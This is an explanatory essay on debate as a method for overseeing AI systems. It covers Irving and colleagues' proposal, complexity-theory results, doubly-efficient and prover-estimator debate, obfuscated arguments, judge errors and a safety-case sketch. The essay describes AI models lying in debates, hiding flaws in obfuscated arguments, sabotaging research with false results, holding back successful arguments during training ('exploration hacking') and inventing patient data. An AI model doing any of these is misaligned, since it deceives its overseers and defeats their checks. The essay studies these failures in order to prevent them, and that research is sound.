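Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. The second debater points out that an express passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. If the first debater has no good reply, Bali wins. The first debater would also lose by changing its answer to Hawaii, because that amounts to admitting that Bali beats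 Alaska.

In a debate, all the possible arguments and replies form a huge tree, and the judge hears only one path through it. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the winner on that path is the debater the judge would pick after considering the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell which of two opening moves is better, but can count the score after two strong players have finished a game.

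The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues hope that training ends near a *Nash equilibrium* in which both debaters are honest. At a Nash equilibrium, neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy. They say only experiments can show whether the hypothesis holds for a given judge and kind of question.

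Unlike a lawyer, a debater doesn't have to defend an assigned side. If one debater recommends paroxetine to the physician, the other can win by pointing out that it interacts with pravastatin, provided it knows about the interaction and can convince the physician. A debater can also answer that nobody can settle the question, but it has to defend that answer too, because otherwise it could safely reply "I don't know" to everything.

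Once training is over, the developer can ask a model for its answer and skip the debate.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

Suppose a judge wants to know the total of 1,024 numbers in a file. One debater, the proposer, claims it is 50,007. The true total is 50,000, and the other debater, the challenger, disputes the claim.

The proposer now has to state the total of the first 512 numbers and the total of the last 512. The judge checks that these add up to 50,007. The challenger picks the half it disputes, and the proposer splits that half into two totals of 256 numbers each. They continue until one number is left, which the judge looks up in the file. A debate might go like this:

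| Numbers still in dispute | True total | Proposer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 50,000 | 50,007 |
| 512 | 25,400 | 25,407 |
| 256 | 12,650 | 12,657 |
| … | … | … |
| 2 | 103 | 110 |
| 1 | 45 | 52 |

The proposer can't escape by splitting the numbers cleverly. If both halves of a false total were true, they would add up to the true total, and the judge would see that they don't match the claim. So at least one half must be false:

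error in the total = error in the first half + error in the second half

The proposer could overstate the first half by 100 and understate the second by 93, but then both halves are false and the challenger can pick either. Every split of a false claim leaves at least one false half, so a challenger that always picks a false half reaches a false claim about a single number after ten halvings.

If the proposer's total is true, the proposer can give true totals at every split, so the last number will match the file whichever halves the challenger picks. Either debater therefore wins by telling the truth.

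The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, whereas adding up the whole list would take 1,023 additions. A list of about a million numbers needs only 20 halvings, and a list of about a billion needs 30. But the judge relies on the challenger to choose the right half each time. If the proposer misstates only one number and the judge picks halves at random, the judge has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching that number.

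The judge also has to be able to see the evidence. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some large number. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ whole numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, far too many to list. But halving the disputed range 100 times leaves a single number, and a computer can quickly check whether it is prime. The debaters have a much harder job because they need to know the counts. The method Irving and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly with the square root of the range, or about 10¹⁵ steps here.

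### From NP to PSPACE

To find out what debate could decide in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, that always finishes in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the question's size), and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. The yes-or-no questions the judge can settle then depend on who is allowed to speak. In the table, q is the question, ∃x means "there is a statement x", and ∀y means "for every reply y".

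| Who speaks | The answer is "yes" if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) accepts | P |
| One model | ∃x such that H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| Two debaters, one statement each | ∃x ∀y such that H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters, many statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … such that H accepts | PSPACE |

If only one model speaks, the judge can check that a proposed round trip visits every town, but not that it is the shortest. In a debate, one model proposes a route, a second tries to find a shorter one, and the judge compares the two lengths. If both models play perfectly, the first wins only by proposing the shortest route.

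*PSPACE* contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, because a computer can try every possible piece of evidence in turn and reuse the same memory. It also includes perfect play in many board games, such as Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Debate can settle questions about very long calculations because each round halves the part in dispute. Suppose a calculation uses 100 bits of memory, each either 0 or 1. The memory can be in only 2¹⁰⁰ states, and a calculation that returned to an earlier state would repeat forever. So a calculation that finishes takes at most about 10³⁰ steps. The proposer claims that it ends in "yes" and states what the memory contains halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half of the calculation can't have gone as stated, and the challenger picks that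 half. They then repeat the process on that half. After 100 halvings, the judge checks the single step that remains.

Debate with a polynomial number of statements can't decide questions outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could work through every possible debate, one after another, and find out who wins with perfect play.

### What the analogy leaves out

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the results as a sign that the judge need not limit the model.

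Unlike debaters in the theory, real debaters don't play perfectly. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. Researchers didn't prove that no shorter trip exists until May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. If Helsgaun's route had been slightly too long, a challenger might still have failed to find a better one, and the judge would have accepted the false claim that it was the shortest, because a debate shows only that this challenger found no winning reply.

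Training may also fail to find a winning strategy even when one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, criticise earlier theory for assuming that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters must learn this from one verdict at a time. They found cases in which opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A debater rewarded only for winning has no reason to choose arguments whose verdicts would help both debaters learn.

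Lechner and colleagues also doubt that computing power is AI's most important advantage. They expect AI to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world that people haven't learned. One such fact is that paroxetine and pravastatin interact, which no amount of calculation would reveal to someone without the patient records.

Training could also be unstable. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer see any, and then start losing to a debater that lies.

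Debate can also fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the debaters disagree about how an epidemic will develop, and each day's outcome depends partly on luck. A dishonest proposer could predict slightly better luck than average for every day. No single day would look implausible, but the final result would be extremely unlikely. Repeatedly halving the period wouldn't expose this, because the judge ends up checking only one day.

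### Human judgement as an oracle

Debate uses two models, but in 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a judge can, in theory, settle any question in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted model. The method needs a complete mathematical description of the calculation, which the judge turns into equations. The judge then asks the model about values that don't correspond to any real case. This doesn't work if one step of the calculation is "ask a person whether this clause is fair", because nobody can write that step as an equation, and a person can't judge a clause that doesn't exist.

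Researchers treat human judgement as an *oracle*, something that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the PSPACE result for debate still holds when a calculation consults an oracle, but Shamir's result doesn't.

Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a person would accept every one. To check a single model's answer that the contract is acceptable, the judge has to read all of it, because one bad clause would change the answer. If a second model argues against that answer, the judge can read just the clause it objects to.

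Chen and colleagues point out that this requires debaters of equal ability, one of whom tells the truth. They prove that one model is enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same if a small share of the human judgements change. In a simplified version, the conclusion can be wrong only if at least 5% of the judgements are false. If it is wrong, a judge who checks 60 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding a false one. The contract isn't robust, but a conclusion supported by a large majority of studies would be.

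*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these theorems define what is correct by the human's judgements. They can guarantee that a debate reaches the conclusion a person would reach after checking every step, but if the person would misjudge a step, the resulting mistake counts as correct.

### Limiting the honest debater's work

In the original theory, an honest debater might need an astronomical amount of computing to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets out rules under which the honest debater needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem. "Doubly-efficient" means that the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. Under these rules, the honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

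The proposer carries out the task and writes down every step, including its predictions of what a person would say wherever the task calls for human judgement. The challenger points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. To total the list of 1,024 numbers, the proposer would write down all 1,023 additions. The challenger would point to one incorrect addition or misread number, so the judge would check a single item instead of ten additions.

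An honest proposer only has to do the task and record it. An honest challenger does the same task and looks for the first place where the two records differ. The proposer's record is correct up to that point, so its step there must be wrong. However long a liar spends composing a record that ends in a false answer, it must differ from the correct one somewhere. For a task of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T × log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

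The rules also allow *cross-examination*, in which the judge and the debaters question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. A lying proposer then can't adapt its account to each question, because another copy might answer differently. With a language model, a developer can create a separate copy by removing the earlier messages before asking a question.

People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the method to uncertain judgements. In their example, a researcher wants to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The proposer leaves out one study and predicts a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger objects, several people assess the study. The proposer wins if close to 75% of them find the flaw.

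This works only if small errors in the predictions don't add up to a large error in the result. Suppose a plan succeeds only if 1,000 people independently approve their parts of it. The plan is certain to succeed if each person is certain to approve, but it succeeds only 37% of the time if each approves with a probability of 99.9%. A liar could exploit this by making 1,000 errors that are each too small to notice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a number K to limit how sensitive the result may be. Shifting every judgement's probability by at most one percentage point must shift the result's probability by less than K percentage points.

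The number of human judgements then grows with K² but still doesn't depend on the length of the task. It can be very large, though. With K = 1, the published rules have the judge measure a probability to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million human judgements. The theorem doesn't show that a developer could afford that many.

The debaters must also write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. Some correct answers may have no such argument of manageable length. The original form of debate could in principle handle these answers, but only if the debaters had unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, it is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find.

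Later rules cover more kinds of problem. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proved in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that their rules are about as efficient as possible for a debate that can use human judgement only by asking questions. To do much better, researchers would have to assume something about how people judge.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define *debate query complexity* as the fewest bits of the question and the debate that the judge must read to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly.

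Suppose a program answers a question using s simple operations, each of which combines two bits into one. The proposer writes down the result of every operation, and the challenger gives the number of one that it says is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then reads the two inputs and the result of the disputed operation:

bits read ≤ log₂ s + 3

For about a million operations (2²⁰), this comes to 23 bits. Doubling the number of operations adds only one bit.

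The same method can shorten the judge's work in any debate. If the judge would normally run a long program to decide who won, the proposer can write out that program's steps and the challenger can point to a mistake in them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method to prove that for every question in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

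They also proved that the judge can't do much better. Where the judge looks next can depend on the value of each bit read, and a bit has only two values, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can look in fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. If every one of a question's n bits can affect the answer, the judge must be able to look at any of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. For a question of a million bits, this is about 20. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most a few bits.

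According to the paper, a judge needs to read about 20 bits for a million-bit question, however hard the question is. By the formula, a judge whose own program takes a trillion operations would read about 43. But the human effort behind each bit varies widely. Reading "step 48,213 is wrong" takes a second, while deciding whether a clinical study is flawed may take a day. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need so little checking.

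### What a real guarantee would need

A developer who wants to rely on debate has to show that the theory applies to a particular model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what this would take. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper's safety case concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

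**Training has come close to equilibrium.** Neither debater should be able to do much better by changing its strategy. Scores that have stopped improving are some evidence of this, but they might also level off because a model avoids certain successful arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. They suggest testing for it by training one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's score hardly drops, it probably wasn't holding back. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

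**Near equilibrium, the model is rarely wrong.** The developer can't check this directly because the correct answers are unknown for the questions that matter. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each path. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that those answers are mostly true. Debate must therefore avoid obfuscated arguments, and small errors along the way must not change the conclusion.

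Part of showing that the full process would find the truth is showing that the human input is good enough. Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but systematic errors won't. If a model stands in for the human judges, it must also predict their verdicts accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts of the case. They suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, though people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects as well.

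**The error rate doesn't drift once the model is in use.** It could drift if new tasks differ from those in training, or if the model behaves differently once training ends. The plan is to keep training the model while it is in use. Debates continue to assess its answers and actions, and the developer regularly trains it on the verdicts.

**The remaining errors do tolerable damage.** Buhl and colleagues assume that the model chose each remaining error to do as much harm as possible, so they limit what the model can do. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and produces a research paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. The paper has to pass several separate debates before anyone uses it. If the model takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 0.1% are bad, there will be at most one bad action per run on average. The developer then has to show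 that sabotage would take many more.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make this case convincingly with the methods available when they wrote. Even if every part held, it would cover only uses in which a few mistakes can't cause a disaster, because retraining the model afterwards can't undo irreparable harm from a single action.

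## Why an honest debater can lose

In theory, a debater who lies loses because the opponent points out the flaw in the argument and the judge recognises it. In practice, the honest debater may be unable to find the flaw, and the judge may get the last question wrong. It also isn't obvious how the judge should pick a winner.

### What the judge has to assume

When the debate about the 1,024 numbers ends, the judge has looked up only one of them. If it matches the proposer's claim, the other 1,023 are still unchecked. If it doesn't, the proposer has made a mistake, but another mistake could cancel it out and leave the total right. A judge who votes for whichever total seems more likely has therefore learned little, and the debaters gain little by splitting their claims into parts the judge can check.

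The judge therefore needs a stricter rule, under which whoever is right about the last number wins the whole debate and any unchallenged claim counts as true. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, finds this a strange way for a person to behave. He points out in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that the judge must believe claims about large calculations until somebody disproves them, and must assume that at least one debater is honest.

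*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues arrived at such a rule at OpenAI in 2019, using people as debaters and judges. One debater defended the right answer to a physics question and the other a wrong one. A typical question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges who knew less physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes.

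At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. The researchers then had the debaters break their arguments into a few short claims, object to each other's claims, and argue about one disputed objection in the next round. The winner of the last round won the debate. Dishonest debaters then used vague words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Cross-examination helped to prevent this.

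If the debaters stopped early because they no longer disputed any objection, the judge assumed the remaining claims had no obvious flaws. This rewards a debater for pointing out flaws, but it also means a flawed argument wins if nobody can find the flaw.

### Arguments too large to search

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that dishonest debaters can often exploit this rule with an *obfuscated argument*. This is a wrong argument with so many steps that neither the debaters nor the judge can find the flaw, even if both debaters know that the conclusion is false.

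Suppose the challenger in the debate about the 1,024 numbers has learned from a reliable source that the total is 50,000, but has never added up any part of the list. When the proposer claims 50,007 and splits the claim into a subtotal for each half of the list, the challenger knows that at least one subtotal is wrong but not which. If only one number is misstated, guessing at every split would almost never lead the challenger to it.

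Barnes and Christiano give an example in which neither debater knows where the flaw in the dishonest argument is. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can choose a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one claim must be false. But a debater who could always tell which one was false could find the factors by repeating the process with different values of X, and no published method can find them quickly for a number this large.

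A debater can construct such arguments with a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion, it picks a related statement, A, that is about 50% likely to be true. It then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is the conclusion. Because the conclusion is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and an opponent who knows nothing about A can't tell which. With suitable choices, the debater can keep splitting the claims similarly, so that one in four is false, then one in eight, and after ten rounds one in 1,024.

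Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

A judge who rejects a long argument whenever the opponent says it contains a mistake somewhere can end up rejecting honest arguments too, since they can be just as long. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right, and the judge has time to check 50 at random. If one step is wrong, the judge will still find no mistake 95% of the time, just as if the argument were sound. In both cases, one debater says the argument is reliable and the other says it hides a mistake. Liars can win with such arguments if the judge accepts them, but if the judge rejects them, liars can defeat a true argument by claiming that it has a flaw they can't find.

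Two of the honest physics arguments already contained more than 20 claims each when they were less than half written out, and one mistake could undermine the whole argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

An honest debater could try to convince the judge that a flaw in its argument would be easy to find. This might work for RSA-2048, because checking the proof behind the quick test is much easier than finding the factors, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. But a physicist may trust an argument because it resembles many problems they have solved before, and it is hard to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument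 that would justify the same confidence in the judge.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can rely on an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search, or robust enough to survive several mistakes. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the second debater an easier job. It doesn't have to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. The game works as follows:

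1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits its claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the claim they support.
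4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from that verdict.

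Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Suppose the prover defends a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In the original game, the honest debater would have to attack one of them and would have a 10% chance of choosing the right one. Here the estimator gives the answer a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%, adding that exactly one is false. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them. It then picks a subclaim at random, says that 90% is too low, and the judge settles the matter. If the subclaim is true, the prover gains 0.1, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.9:

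average gain = 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also gains nothing on average. A prover that doesn't know where its own flaw is can't profit from hiding it.

This works only if the size of the error counts. Barnes and Christiano noticed that if the estimate that looks more accurate wins, a debater who says a claim is 99.99% likely to be true beats one who correctly says 98% whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time.

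### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest estimator can also exploit these rules. Suppose the right answer depends on 50 subclaims, all of which are true. The estimator gives the answer only a 50% chance of being right and each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, and says that no two subclaims are ever false together. These figures are consistent, since 50 × 1% = 50%. The prover knows the answer is right, but whichever subclaim it picks, it can show only that the estimator is off by one percentage point.

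Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how sensitive the conclusion may be to errors in the subclaims, as the rules for doubly-efficient debate also do. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The argument with 50 subclaims has a ρ of 50. Suppose another argument concludes that most of 90 studies found that a drug works, because 60 of them did. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong for that conclusion to be false. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is at most 0.6. The chance that 15 or more are wrong is at most 0.6 ÷ 15, or 4%, even if the studies tend to be wrong together, so this argument has a ρ of 4.

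An estimator that gives this conclusion only a 50% chance must be at least 12.5 points (50 ÷ 4) off on one of the studies, and the prover can pick that study. In the next round, the error could shrink by another factor of four. To compensate, the rules multiply the stakes by ρ every round, so the prover eventually gains more from exposing the estimator than it lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns at least a certain average reward against any estimator if it has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. They also prove that if a prover answers some questions wrongly, some estimator lowers its average reward roughly in proportion to the share of wrong answers. Training for reward therefore favours right answers, and developers can use the prover's average reward to check whether training has worked.

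If no stable argument exists, an honest prover can lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to gain. The rules reject some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano describe would probably be rejected, since a mistake in any one of many claims could undermine them. Mathematical proofs are unstable too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs in Lean and using debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence.

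The original 2025 version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly, which the 2026 version corrects. The corrected theorem still leaves a large gap between theory and training. Its limit on the computing the estimator needs includes a factor of 8 to the power of the number of subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find it. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the prover could still gain by lying about a few of them.

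Li and colleagues found simpler rules for the same kind of problem, with a guarantee that holds for every question. The prover says which subclaims are true. The opponent can then either win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. Suppose the prover says that 60 of 90 studies support a conclusion, when at most 45 do. At least 15 of those 60 claims are lies, so picking one of the 60 at random finds a lie at least a quarter of the time. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion, a single lie could be enough to create the majority, so the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive.

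Over five rounds with a ρ of 4, the opponent has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of following the lies to a claim that the judge can see is false. About 3,000 debates would give it a 95% chance of doing so at least once. That is a lot of debates for one question, but far fewer than the number of parts in the full argument, which is almost six billion after five rounds if every claim has 90 subclaims. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does, which should make training easier than with prover-estimator debate.

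### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Under both sets of rules, the judge still has to be right about the last, simple claim. If the judge makes a systematic error there, a dishonest debater will keep winning with the same lie.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes a way to limit this damage. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. The debater who argues against a claim may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with its own.

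If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the other side can win only with an argument that survives every possible set of errors of that size. The judge's real errors are one such set, so they can't make a false answer win.

To stop the debater from changing its marks during the debate, the developer saves a copy of it at the start. The copy decides whether to mark each question, and the developer resets it after each decision. The developer also tests the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. The copy would need to have worked out in advance which questions to mark, which could be very hard. UK AISI is also unsure how much of the guarantee holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

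The proposal also depends on which questions ε refers to. Suppose the judge is a physician who is wrong about 1% of the medical questions in ordinary work. Rare drug combinations make up 0.5% of all the questions, and the physician gets 80% of those wrong, which adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall error rate. But trained debaters might learn to win by arguing about rare combinations. If all the questions in their debates were about rare combinations, the physician would be wrong 80% of the time.

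If the 1% refers to the questions in these debates, the debater can overrule only one in 100 answers, far too few to correct the judge's mistakes. If it refers to ordinary questions, the debater can mark every question about rare combinations, because they make up only 0.5% of the total. It can then block any claim about these combinations, true or false. So an honest debater could never establish that paroxetine and pravastatin interact if its argument relied on the judge's answers to such questions.

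Developers can observe which questions arise in debates, but may not know what people ordinarily ask. A reader of the proposal objected that nobody can measure ε for questions without known answers. One suggestion was to estimate it by having larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. The second method finds the largest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate.

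### What wrong verdicts do to learning

The proposal from UK AISI concerns debaters that already play well. Lechner and colleagues studied how wrong verdicts affect debaters that are still learning. In their model, the debaters see only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers.

Suppose the best learning strategy gives d wrong answers in the worst case when the judge is perfect. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems, k wrong verdicts from the judge force the debaters to give a number of wrong answers that grows in proportion to d × k.

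The proof uses a single yes-or-no question that comes up repeatedly. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments. If the answer is yes, exactly one of them convinces the judge; if the answer is no, none does. The two debaters each try one argument per round, so together they can try all 40 in 20 rounds. They don't know the answer during those rounds, and if they alternate between answering yes and no, they are wrong in ten of them.

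Now suppose the judge might fail to recognise the convincing argument up to five times. The debaters can't conclude that the answer is no until they have tried every argument six times. This takes 120 rounds, and if they keep alternating, they are wrong 60 times. The possibility of five wrong verdicts therefore adds 50 mistakes.

When a model learns from labelled answers, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes, plus a smaller term. Wrong verdicts do more damage in a debate because a debater who loses can't tell whether the answer was wrong, the argument was poor or the judge misunderstood. But Lechner and colleagues found a strategy that limits the damage. For any problem that debaters can learn with at most d mistakes under a perfect judge, it makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average when k verdicts are wrong.

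In this example, the judge's errors come at the worst possible moments, but random errors can be just as harmful. Suppose the right answer wins in three quarters of the possible exchanges of arguments. Debaters who choose arguments at random and give the answer that has won most often so far make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If the judge also rules for the wrong answer in a random third of debates, the right answer wins only half the time (⅔ × ¾ = ½). The verdicts then don't indicate which answer is right, so the debaters do no better than guessing.

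Competition between debaters can also make right answers harder to reach. In a third example, the debaters need to learn the answer to one question, which the judge always decides correctly. The answer to every other question is known to be no, but one of the proposer's two possible arguments is open to attack, and the proposer can't tell which. Debaters who cooperate to find right answers make at most one mistake, because they learn the unknown answer from the judge's first verdict on that question.

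A proposer whose only goal is to win may never learn the answer to the unknown question. It can lose half the debates on the other questions even though its answers are right, and no strategy can guarantee fewer losses. Guessing at random on the unknown question forever therefore doesn't make its worst case worse. Remembering the judge's verdict wouldn't make it worse either, and any sensible proposer would do that. The example shows that competing debaters can play optimally by this worst-case standard and still fail to learn, though real ones might do better.

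The challenger's goal matters too. If it aims only to limit its losses in the worst case, every strategy is equally good, because a proposer with the right answers and the best arguments would win every debate. So the challenger has no reason to object to a liar. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the debates the challenger lost but could have won. If the judge is reliable, the number of wrong answers can't exceed these avoidable losses plus the proposer's losses.

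### Does every bad argument have a rebuttal?

Changing the rewards doesn't help if nothing the challenger could say would change the judge's mind. Demski asks when such a rebuttal exists, starting from a hypothesis by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, that if an outcome is terrible by human standards, someone could always explain to a person why. Demski adds that every bad argument, including every bad rebuttal, must also have a rebuttal that a person would recognise. Otherwise, a model could learn to talk the judge out of good proposals.

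Demski considers the hypothesis plausible but not clearly true. It is hard to say what it would mean for something to violate our values if nobody could ever explain to us how. That reasoning is less convincing for questions of fact. A long argument may contain a mistake that any judge would recognise once someone pointed it out, but that doesn't help if nobody can find the mistake.

Even if every bad argument has a good rebuttal, a good argument may have a bad rebuttal that persuades the judge. To discourage bad rebuttals, Demski proposed scoring each statement separately. A debater gains one point for a rebuttal that convinces the judge, loses two if the opponent then rebuts it, and can concede without losing more points. A convincing rebuttal is then worth making only if the chance that the opponent will successfully answer it is below 50%. If honest debaters can usually expose a false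 rebuttal, making one loses points on average.

But if a debater can find a convincing reply to anything, true or false, honesty is only one of several stable outcomes, and training could end at another. Two debaters who expect each other to lie may both prefer to concede early, leaving a bad proposal unchallenged. After talking with another researcher, Rohin Shah, Demski admitted that he had little argument for his scoring system. If dishonest debaters never run out of convincing replies, the judge can't tell an honest outcome from a dishonest one under any scoring system. Shah thought debate has to assume they do run out. Demski preferred the weaker assumption that convincing dishonest replies are harder to find during training than honest ones.

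## Knowledge the judge has not realised

An honest debater can win only if it can say something that changes the judge's mind. Sometimes it can't, even though the model has learned something that should change the decision. *Unrealised knowledge* is anything the model has learned that the judge hasn't realised and that would change the right decision. Whether training on the judge's approval can bring it out depends on why the judge hasn't realised it.

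### Three reasons to approve paroxetine

The missing knowledge may be an *unnoticed consequence* of things the judge already believes. Suppose the physician has read the 2011 article about paroxetine and pravastatin, and the patient's chart lists both pravastatin and diabetes. The physician is in a hurry and prescribes paroxetine without connecting these facts. If this happens only occasionally, an imitator that always gives the most common answer will avoid the mistake, and the physician's average ratings will favour a safer drug. If physicians nearly always miss the connection, imitation and acceptance on sight both reward paroxetine. Debate still rewards the safer drug, because the opponent only has to mention the pravastatin.

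Other consequences are much harder to see. The local smoothing conjecture follows from axioms that mathematicians had accepted for generations, but nobody proved it for 35 years. A debater may need a very long argument to show a judge such a consequence, and an obfuscated argument could be just as long. Still, the judge already knows all the facts needed to settle the question.

Before May 2011, the physician lacked *unseen evidence*, meaning evidence the judge doesn't have but could check. The hospital records existed, but the physician had no reason to look at them. Imitation and acceptance on sight reward paroxetine here. Debate can reward a safer drug if the physician can examine the records, much as in experiments where debaters quote from a text hidden from the judge.

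How the physician checks them matters. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. For example, an organiser can check a conference schedule by picking one of its requirements at random and comparing it with fixed records. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks one, the check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

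The physician has better odds. Suppose blood sugar didn't rise on average, and the model invented the rise of 19 mg/dl among 135 patients by adding 95 mg/dl to a fifth of the readings. A physician who compares 14 randomly chosen readings with the hospital's originals has about a 96% chance of finding a false one. But under the paper's rules, one failed check is enough to reject a claim. A physician who makes a mistake in 1% of comparisons would reject a true claim 13% of the time with 14 checks, so more checks aren't always better. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can still choose which true facts the judge sees, even when the verdict is correct.

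The hardest case is an *unexplained regularity*, a pattern the model has learned from data that nobody can explain. Suppose a model trained on millions of patient records predicts that a patient's blood sugar will rise by 40 mg/dl on paroxetine. The prediction depends on thousands of small details in the chart, none of which would persuade anyone on its own. The only reason available is that similar patients tend to do badly. Christiano compares such knowledge to human intuition. A programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain, and be able to justify this only by pointing out that such feelings have usually been right.

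Imitation and acceptance on sight again reward the answer "paroxetine". Debate probably does too, because the opponent can reply that no study has found a problem and that the warning comes without a reason.

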